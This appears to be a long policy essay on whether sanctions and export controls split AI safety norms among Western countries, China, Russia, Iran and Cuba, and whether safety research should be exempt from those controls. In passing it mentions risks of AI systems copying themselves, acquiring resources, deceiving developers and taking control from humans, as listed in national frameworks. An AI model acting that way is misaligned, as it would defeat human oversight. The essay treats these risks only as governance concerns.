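China takes part in much of the scientific work. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence on advanced AI with guidance from more than 100 experts. China has a nominee on the advisory panel, two of the senior advisers are at Tsinghua, and one of the writers works for Concordia AI. But none of the 18 companies that reviewed drafts is Chinese, so the companies that train China's models have no formal part in the report.

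Senior scientists from China and the West also meet unofficially at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where they agree on statements about extreme risks. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Participants speak for themselves, so their statements don't commit any government or company.

Russia, Iran and Cuba are missing from the smaller technical bodies but present in most of the larger political ones. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February, including all four restricted countries, the United States and Ukraine. The declaration is a weak safety norm because its projects are voluntary and, although it mentions secure and trustworthy AI, it does not use the word "safety". Signing it also doesn't show how much a country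 took part in the summit. One participant found Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

The UN's new scientific panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists their nationalities. Cuba has no expert on the panel, but most of the UN's 193 member states don't either.

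### Exclusion and refusal

A country can be absent because others kept it out or because it chose not to join. The national seats on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report* went to the 30 countries invited to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, according to the British government's list of panel members, last updated in July 2025. Russia, Iran and Cuba have no seat because Britain did not invite them, and no sanctions law required that choice. Britain did invite China, a year after the United States had restricted chip exports to it, so export controls alone did not decide who came.

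China's absence from the international network of safety institutes is harder to interpret. The network began in 2024 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India and Brazil are also absent, and neither is under American sanctions. China's own association of safety bodies dates from February 2025, after the network had formed. The members may not have wanted China to join, China may not have asked, or both.

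The clearest refusals have come from the United States. China signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to. A year later, the General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China and Iran spoke about what the panel should do for developing countries. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert's links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United States had an official on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* in July 2025 but is not among the countries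 named in the 2026 edition, although many of the writers are at American universities. None of this has anything to do with sanctions on the four countries, but a government can weaken common norms by leaving a body as well as by keeping others out.

### The bodies that Russia and China lead

President Vladimir Putin announced the AI Alliance Network in December 2024 to link national AI associations from the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Iran, with associations elsewhere. Its first members came from countries including Brazil, China, India, South Africa, Serbia and Indonesia. Reuters' *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance* (2024) lists its stated aims as joint research on technology and regulation and a market for members' AI products. Putin wanted to challenge American dominance after the large chipmakers had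 stopped exporting to Russia.

By November 2025 the network had 17 associations from 14 countries, including Cuba, and the Russian AI Alliance ran its secretariat. These figures come from a Khaleej Times interview with Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank (*Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture*, 2025). He said the network included the BRICS countries but did not name every member, so the table lists Iran as only probable. The network held nine workshops on the future of AI in countries including China, Serbia and Pakistan. Topics included AI safety technology, explainability, general AI and agents. Vedyakhin also wants BRICS countries to align their legal and ethical rules.

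The interview is partly an advertisement for Sberbank's products, and he gives no example of a safety test or rule that the members have agreed on. The network is good evidence of a separate forum, but not yet of separate norms. Sanctions affect who can join the network. Because the US Treasury put Sberbank on the SDN list in 2022, an American safety group would probably need a licence to take part in a project that the bank pays for or runs.

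The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, is more ambitious. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Cuba, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil and Venezuela (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Iran's ambassador signed on 31 July, along with representatives of Vietnam, Sudan and several other countries (Fudan University, 2026). The organization's objectives include widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical AI (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026).

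China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, so the organisation is not plainly hostile to the UN. Its members do not form a closed bloc either, since Brazil and Indonesia, both founders, also have seats on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. If that training covers safety, a Cuban who can't go to Berkeley might learn to test models in Shanghai, and would probably bring home Chinese methods.

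### Tests

The network of safety institutes completed its first joint guidance on testing in July 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full abilities, and keeping logs. AISI published it openly for independent testers everywhere, so a group in Moscow or Tehran can follow it even though the Russian and Iranian governments had no say in it.

Chinese tests overlap with Western ones but include much that Western institutes don't measure. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires providers of public chatbots to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group covers political offences such as inciting subversion or undermining national unity. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it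 should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Western testers also measure refusals, often with questions about weapons or hacking.

In practice, one side can test the other's models. The British and American institutes could test Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, because its weights were public. Chinese officials have called for the two sides to recognize each other's test results. That would be harder to arrange, because each side would have to trust how the other ran its tests.

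Tests for the most dangerous abilities are the least likely to be shared. According to AISI's summary of its contribution, Canada's safety institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive details of tests on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is sensible because the questions could help an attacker, but it means countries outside the network can copy its general methods more easily than its most important tests.

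### Where the rules agree

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, an advisory document that a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers risks that many Western researchers would also list. These include faulty or biased models, data leaks, cyberattacks and help with making weapons, as well as the possibility that AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans.

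Western company frameworks are narrower and have a more definite structure. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A company typically names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and tests whether a new model is close to having it. If so, the company promises to strengthen safeguards before releasing the model, or not to release it. Most of these promises are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

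Some Chinese work has the same structure. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The Chinese developer Zhipu promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish its own framework. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company still released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, a precaution American companies also use. One company's release is weak evidence, but it is an example of a Western-style safety practice continuing after a listing.

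Russia's rules cover advanced AI in less detail. Its AI ethics code, which large Russian companies signed in 2021, is voluntary and applies only to civilian uses. It holds humans responsible for what AI systems do and calls for safety, security and protection from discrimination. A 2024 law requires companies that test AI under special experimental rules to insure against the harm it might cause. The planned AI law, with its register of "trusted" models, would add compulsory inspection for state bodies and critical infrastructure. These measures address liability and cybersecurity more than the risk of a model deceiving its developers. Iran and Cuba have national AI strategies, but their safety rules are much less developed than China's.

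| Question | China | Russia | Western company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone test the model? | Yes, before a public chatbot launches | Planned for state bodies and critical infrastructure | Yes, by the company's own promise |
| Is misuse covered? | Yes, including weapons and hacking | Mainly as information security | Yes, usually the main concern |
| Must humans stay in control? | Yes, as a principle | Yes, in the voluntary ethics code | Often, through tests for loss of control |
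| Does safety include political content? | Yes, by law | In practice, through filters | Generally no |

The Chinese, Western and Russian approaches are most alike in their principles, which include testing, preventing misuse and keeping humans in charge. They differ on who does the checking. A Chinese provider answers to a regulator before launch, a Western company answers largely to itself, and in Russia the security agencies would carry out inspections.

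### Where safety means political control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's rules apply it to the political system as well as to people. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A model that accurately answers a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests could therefore fail a safety test in Beijing, while a Western tester might count a refusal to answer as a fault. The political filters on Russian models serve a similar purpose.

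Political censorship is the strongest evidence that safety norms differ. It also affects counts of safety work, since a Chinese company can employ a large safety team that mostly screens political content. But the same Chinese framework covers biological weapons and the loss of human control, so cooperation on those subjects does not require agreement on free speech.

The two purposes can be hard to separate, as China's labelling rules show. Since September 2025, services in China have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video where they might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. The EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, but countries can use nearly the same technical rule very differently. Such labels help people recognise fake videos, but in a country that punishes political speech, a label that identifies the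 service behind a file may also help the authorities trace its source.

### Shared authors and citations

Marina Zhang told The Wire China that her study of US–Chinese co-authorship also found research networks forming two clusters, one around China and the other around the United States. Researchers in separate clusters could easily develop different habits. But her study doesn't single out AI safety, and the two groups may still read each other's work even if they write fewer papers together.

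Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Western researchers had invented the architecture behind today's models, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had since changed other industry practices. This is good evidence that technical ideas still spread across borders, but weaker evidence that safety norms do, because a company has a commercial reason to copy a cheaper training method and less reason to copy a rule that delays a model's release.

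A count of citations between Chinese and Western safety papers would be far more useful, but none seems to exist. It would have to separate work on censorship and ordinary cybersecurity from work on deception, dangerous abilities and loss of control. Iran, Cuba and probably Russia have too few safety papers to measure a trend.

### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

Washington and Beijing have recently negotiated about AI risks without settling their dispute over chips. Before that, they had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for two years. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China seemed to treat the talks as a way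 to help stabilise the whole relationship, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty. The US trade representative said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen the controls to negotiation.

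China agreed to talk anyway. After the two presidents met in Washington a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In its account of the meeting, China also called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

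The November meeting is a stronger test, because the United States tightened its controls in the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Iran, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The written statements released after the talks omit the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what counts as involvement or how either side would check it. President Biden and Xi had set a written precedent in November 2024, two years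 after chip controls took effect, by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The controls still allowed some chip sales during these talks. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 fairly advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, caution that an approval doesn't mean a sale took place. China might have been less willing to talk under a complete ban.

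Even so, the autumn talks are fairly good evidence that export controls do not prevent two governments from agreeing on a principle, but poor evidence of shared practice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders' support creates only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. The talks also provide little evidence about Russia, Iran or Cuba. Washington has announced no comparable AI dialogue with them, and they have less bargaining power because they don't build frontier models.

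### Would the norms diverge without sanctions?

Sanctions could split safety norms by changing whose technology a country uses. For example, a Russian company that has turned to Chinese chips and models may find it easiest to use Chinese tests too. Exclusion can also create resentment. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese companies to build their own AI ecosystem. These commentators have an interest in saying that the curbs will fail, but China's scientific bodies did turn towards domestic conferences after the NeurIPS dispute. However, countries that use different chips can still agree on what makes a model dangerous.

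Domestic politics explains the content rules much better. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which required companies to promote mainstream values, took effect in March 2022, seven months before the main chip controls, and its internet censorship is much older. Orlova argues that sanctions alone cannot explain the changes in Russian science, because the state was also reorganising research for war. Lifting sanctions would probably not persuade either government to drop its political filters. American policy has domestic causes too, as the objection to the UN panel on sovereignty grounds shows.

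Open publication may keep safety norms common, since most safety papers, many benchmarks and the institutes' testing guidance are free online, and Chinese companies release weights that Western testers can examine. Xiao (2026) also argues, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that governments can cooperate on practical measures while they compete. But publication works less well for weapons tests and incident reports, which people are less willing to share, and for the judgement that testers learn from one another, which is hard to write down. The translated Soviet journals that American mathematicians largely ignored had the same limitation.

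These explanations can all be partly right, and several observations would help to separate them:

- Shanghai Jiao Tong University joined the Pentagon's research-security list in July 2026, while Tsinghua remains off the US lists. If restrictions cause divergence, safety researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong should start to cite Western work and use Western tests less, compared with those at Tsinghua.
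- Vietnam and Saudi Arabia censor the internet but are under no US embargo. If their safety rules come to resemble China's on political content, domestic politics is the more likely cause.
- If publication holds norms together, Chinese and Western methods should stay close on subjects with open benchmarks and drift apart on biological weapons and hacking, where testers keep more secret.
- If Beijing suspends the dialogue or stops reporting incidents soon after a new round of chip controls, that would support the view that restrictions damage cooperation. If reports continue through several rounds, the controls probably matter less.

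The comparison between the two Chinese universities is the most promising, because both are under the same government and content rules. Given publication delays, it will need at least two or three years of papers. The Pentagon may also have chosen Shanghai Jiao Tong because its military ties were already making Western partners wary, so the comparison would need to start several years before July 2026.

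## Should AI safety research be exempt from the restrictions?

The existing exemptions cover particular activities, such as publishing a paper, and none depends on whether the work makes AI safer. The most developed arguments about a broader exemption come from other disputes. Physicists and Ukrainian scientists have argued since 2022 about whether science should be exempt from sanctions, and security analysts have examined whether the United States can share safety research with China without strengthening Chinese AI.

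### Physicists against sanctions on scientists

In March 2022, physicists at CERN and the German laboratory DESY founded the Science4Peace Forum to oppose sanctions on scientists. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (Albrecht, Ali and colleagues, 2023) argues that such sanctions put no pressure on the Russian government and often hurt people who have publicly opposed the war. One contributor, the theoretical physicist John Ellis, notes that CERN kept working with Soviet scientists after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. Before 2022, CERN had cut off only Serbia and Montenegro, following a UN Security Council resolution.

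Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, sees "minimal risk of sharing dual-use technologies", because Russian scientists on military projects do not publish in open-access journals. Another physicist, Hryn'ova (2026), gives the best reply in *There is nothing apolitical about the scientists behind Russian weapons*. The town of Dubna is home to both the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) and Raduga, a missile design bureau. The two worked together to set up the local university, where JINR scientists teach students whom Dubna's companies later recruit. The town's arms industry produces the Kh-101, the type of missile that killed 24 people in a Kyiv apartment building in May 2026.

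Hryn'ova's example is a serious problem for Science4Peace, because *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone et al., 2024) proposes JINR as a channel through which Russians could keep working with CERN. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025) points out that JINR promises its results serve only peaceful purposes, but that promise doesn't control where graduates work.

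Some direct evidence also counts against Glazov's claim. A Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *ГУР оприлюднило досьє 17 російських вчених, які працюють на ВПК ворога*, describes dossiers that Ukraine's military intelligence released in September 2026 on 17 Russian scientists who allegedly develop weapons while cooperating with colleagues abroad. The agency serves one side in the war, and 17 people are a tiny fraction of Russian scientists, but even a few confirmed cases would show that military and open research are less separate than Glazov believes.

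His argument is even weaker for AI. An arms maker has little use for a paper on the Higgs boson, but it could benefit from a paper on making models follow instructions, even if it publishes nothing itself.

Ellis and Altmann and colleagues also fear that scientists whom the West excludes will turn to military research. This is plausible, but they give no figures. The Russian government is already pushing students toward military research. Orlova reports that the government reserves free university places for engineering courses linked to the arms industry and limits paid places in the humanities and social sciences.

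### Ukrainian calls for a boycott

*An open letter from scientists of Ukraine and diaspora* (2023) argues for a boycott of Russian science because Russian universities and laboratories supply the knowledge and skilled workers behind new weapons, and because every paper or talk with a Russian affiliation makes Russia look like an accepted member of the international community. The letter asks journals to reject papers from Russian institutions and calls for a ban on selling scientific equipment to those institutions. The boycott would cover "all forms of scientific activity", so AI safety research would not be exempt. Cooperation could resume once Russia had withdrawn from all Ukrainian territory, stopped fighting and fundamentally changed its policies.

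The letter's demands concern institutions, so most of them would not affect a Russian who moved to a university in Berlin. *Russian universities must suffer tougher sanctions*, in Times Higher Education, supports another appeal that would also deny Russian and Belarusian citizens access to publishers' materials. Read literally, that includes emigrants who left because they opposed the war. More than 8,000 scientists and educators signed the appeal, including three Nobel prizewinners.

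Ukrainian institutions don't always ask for a boycott. In July 2026 the presidents of six national academies signed the *Open Letter from Ukrainian Scientists to the International Scientific Community* (Ukrainet, 2026). They asked for condemnation of the attacks on Ukrainian science, help with rebuilding laboratories, and more grants and joint research. None of their six requests concerns Russian scientists. ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, had adopted a similar appeal in May.

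After a Russian drone hit the head office of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences on 28 September, the academy urged scientists to cut their ties with Russia and said there could be "no science above politics", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyiv academy urges scientists to cut Russia ties after drone strike* (2026). A month later, the education and digital ministries called for an end to institutional cooperation with Russia in research, publishing and editing, according to *Україна закликає міжнародну спільноту припинити співпрацю з російськими науковими установами* by the state news agency Укрінформ.

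The strongest objection to a boycott is that it harms people with no say over the war and may do little to slow weapons production, since the Russian state and Chinese partners can replace part of what the West withholds. Boycotting AI safety research could also harm people outside Russia. If a group in Moscow found a dangerous flaw in a widely used open-weight model and no journal would publish the finding, everyone who used the model, including Ukrainians, would remain exposed to the flaw.

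That objection does not answer the moral argument, because someone who believes that appearing beside Russian institutions condones the war has a reason to refuse even if refusing changes nothing. The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics has tried to address this concern by letting scientists who do not actively support the war use its name as their affiliation at conferences. This removes the Russian institution's name from the talk, but it does not stop universities from training weapons engineers. However, Dmitry Kazakov, a physicist in Dubna, writes in Albrecht and colleagues' collection that the Russian authorities who pay for conference trips do not accept the substitute affiliation.

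### Targeted sanctions and open doors

Orlova would aim sanctions at people and institutions that contribute directly to military production, mobilisation or state policies that support the war. She would also make it easier for specialists to emigrate, build lasting ties with those who have left, and keep in touch with the part of Russia's academic community she calls "constructive".

Orlova's approach differs from current American practice, as the case of HSE in Moscow shows. Orlova reports that the EU sanctioned HSE's rector after the university began teaching specialists how to operate under sanctions. The Pentagon instead put the whole university on its research-security list. Under Orlova's approach, an HSE student who studies deception in language models could still work with a Western safety group, unless the student's own department was helping the war effort.

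Dubna is a hard case for this approach too, because an institute that designs no weapons can still support arms production by training engineers. Someone would also have to decide which Russian scientists are constructive. If a Western government published a list of them, the FSB could use it to choose whom to investigate, so informal contact might be safer than official approval.

### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

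American research-security officials have two main reasons to resist an exemption. Some listed universities do military research, and safety methods can also make AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) sets out the second concern in detail, though it favours contact with China on less technical subjects.

RAND draws on the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It could do this partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. But American policymakers did not want to give the technology to Pakistan, because they feared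 that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. An army might similarly put AI to more dangerous uses once it seemed reliable. The risk is real but is a poor basis for a general rule, because the same argument would count against almost any safety measure.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. This correlation is good evidence that such benchmarks are a poor way to decide what counts as safety research. It is weaker evidence that safety methods make models more capable, because a more capable model may score higher on a safety test without any extra safety work.

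The risk of sharing safety research depends on the kind of work. A rival could learn almost nothing about building a stronger model from an evaluation standard that specifies how many attempts a model gets at each task, which records testers keep and what result counts as dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues judge such protocols, along with methods of verifying claims about AI systems, to be among the easier subjects for rivals to work on together. But they warn that governments and companies may try to shape standards to their own advantage.

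The test questions are riskier to share than the standard, because a developer can use hacking tasks to train a model as well as to test it. Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that training a model on security material makes it better at hacking. An exemption could therefore cover the standard but not the questions.

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal workings, for example to look for signs that it is deceiving its users. RAND warns that discoveries in this field have occasionally inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips. To develop Hyena, a 2023 alternative to the transformer architecture, researchers compared possible designs using small tasks from earlier interpretability studies. A licensing official could not predict which findings would lead to more efficient designs. But researchers publish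 most of this work, so an exemption would add little risk unless it also covered unpublished methods or the weights of closed models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the hardest of the three to separate. It trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which can make it refuse harmful requests and also follow ordinary instructions much better. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RAND adds that the technique could also train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. The basic method has been public for years, so restricting it now would achieve little, but an American company would have good reason to keep an unpublished improvement from a Chinese competitor.

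RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these things themselves, but argues that even a lead of a few months could be valuable. Kimi is about three months behind the best American model, so a few months may be the entire American lead. The argument is much weaker for Iran and Cuba, where nobody has the chips to train a frontier model, though a more obedient model could still help either state monitor its citizens.

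An exemption for all "AI safety research" would be too broad because it would cover training techniques that make any model more useful. A list of permitted activities would be safer and easier to enforce.

### Vulnerability disclosure

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, has already tried to protect safety work by listing exempt activities. In December 2013 its members agreed to control tools for creating and running "intrusion software", along with the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did so because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments. But a researcher who explained to a foreign company exactly how an attacker could break into its product might also have needed an export licence.

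Security researchers objected strongly to the new controls. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Tokyo that paid people to find flaws in phones so that manufacturers could fix them, citing the difficulty of complying with the controls. The US Commerce Department's proposed version of the rules drew more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and the department did not adopt it.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The exemption depends on the purpose and the recipient, who must be responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair. An AI safety exemption could work the same way, for example by letting a tester send a foreign developer everything needed to reproduce a dangerous fault in its model.

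The change took four years, and the United States' own revised rules did not take effect until March 2022. An exemption also doesn't limit what a recipient does with the information. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days, so a warning to a Chinese company could help state hackers before a fix is ready.

### Standards work with Huawei

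Huawei's addition to the US Entity List in 2019 made American companies unsure what their engineers could say in technical standards meetings that Huawei attended. Some held back, which left Huawei with more influence over the standards. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share some less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence, if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard in a recognised standards organisation.

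That rule covered only Huawei and its listed affiliates, so companies still had to worry when another listed company took part. In September 2022, the department extended the permission to everyone on the Entity List and added some encryption technology and software. The second rule suggests that the first did not remove enough doubt, though there is no good count of how many American engineers came back.

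This permission may already cover some work on AI testing standards with listed Chinese developers such as Zhipu. But an informal meeting of AI companies might not qualify, because the rule requires a recognised standards organisation. Large companies that were losing influence supported the Huawei rule, whereas few companies would lose money if an AI safety workshop had to exclude a Chinese researcher.

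### Paying former weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center is the best-known precedent for paying scientists in a rival country. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, after the Soviet collapse left many weapons scientists with little or no pay. From 1994 the Moscow-based centre funded civilian research by tens of thousands of scientists and paid grants directly to individuals.

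Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for a 2005 article. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. The grants may have reduced their willingness, but scientists who already preferred working with the West may also have been more likely to apply for them.

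Better evidence comes from the International Science Foundation, which the financier George Soros set up to give $500 each to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. Ina Ganguli compared scientists who just met the publication requirement with those who just missed it, which largely removes differences in ability. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science. Modest stipends could plausibly have a similar effect on safety researchers in Iran or Cuba. But the economic collapse had made $500 unusually valuable, and the Soviet scientists already had laboratories and careers.

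Checking who qualifies is difficult. In 2007 congressional auditors examined a similar programme at the US Energy Department and found that more than half the scientists it paid had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. A fund for AI safety could likewise end up paying applicants who relabel ordinary machine learning as safety work.

The Moscow centre also depended on the Russian government's consent. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the programme, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. The Iranian and Russian governments would probably be much more suspicious of American stipends today than the Russian government was in the 1990s, when it helped to found the programme.

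### Comparing the options

| Option | Who gains most | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General licence for safety stipends | People in Iran, and perhaps Cuba | Funders pay the stipends; the Treasury writes and monitors the licence | Money reaches the state, or recipients come under suspicion at home |
| Guidance against over-compliance | People in Russia and at Entity-Listed Chinese universities | A small amount of official time | Organisations refuse anyway |
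| Meetings in third countries | People who cannot get US visas | Travel, and often a non-American organiser | Participants reveal sensitive details |
| Faster visas | Russian and Chinese researchers | Staff for security checks | Countries lose their few specialists |
| No change | Agencies and universities that prefer simple rules | Lost research and talent | Further restrictions close more routes |

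Clearer guidance is the cheapest of these options and could take effect fastest. The IEEE lifted its limits on Huawei reviewers within days of the Commerce Department explaining the rules, which is good evidence that some organisations will relax their restrictions once they understand what the law requires. Useful guidance would give examples, such as mentoring an unaffiliated student in Moscow or testing a published model with a professor at an Entity-Listed university. It would not restore services that companies withhold for commercial or security reasons, and it could not permit live teaching in Iran, where the law itself is the obstacle.

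A general licence would address that legal obstacle. It could allow Americans to pay and teach individuals who have no listed employer, for specified kinds of work intended for publication. At the MATS rate of $1,600 a week for twelve weeks, 50 stipends would cost $960,000. Banks could still refuse the transfers, and charities that exclude more countries than the law requires would have to change their policies. The Treasury suspended several Iranian licences in August 2026, so a new one seems unlikely soon.

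Meetings in third countries avoid American visa problems but not American sanctions. A US organisation that runs a workshop in Istanbul for Iranians is still providing them a service, so a non-American host and funder could run it much more easily. Participants may also disclose more than they intended, a risk that IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* raises for unofficial dialogues on AI. Limiting the agenda to standards and incident reporting would reduce that risk. Ali and colleagues suggest hybrid conferences and online summer schools, which cost less, but participants in Iran would again need a non-American organiser.

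Faster visas would probably help individual researchers most, by giving them access to colleagues, jobs and models. Iranians and Cubans would also need an exception to the US entry restrictions. But their home countries could lose almost everyone able to test imported AI models. Orlova considers Russia's losses since 2022 insignificant nationally, but estimates that about 30% of staff in certain laboratories at top universities have changed affiliation.

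Orlova wants to help specialists leave Russia so that their skills do not serve the regime. This clearly benefits Russia's opponents when the specialists work on weapons. The benefit is less clear for AI safety, because Russian ministries will keep using AI whether or not anyone in Moscow can find its faults. Still, it would be hard to justify denying someone a visa to preserve their country's safety capacity. Multiple-entry visas would reduce the loss without stopping anyone from leaving, because they let emigrants go home without risking their place abroad. Paid time for emigrants to supervise students at home would also help.

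Without an exemption, safety researchers would face more restrictions over time, because governments keep adding them. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. If the Treasury put one of these companies on the SDN list, American safety researchers could no longer run the joint projects with it that the Entity List allows, though the company's models might remain free to download.
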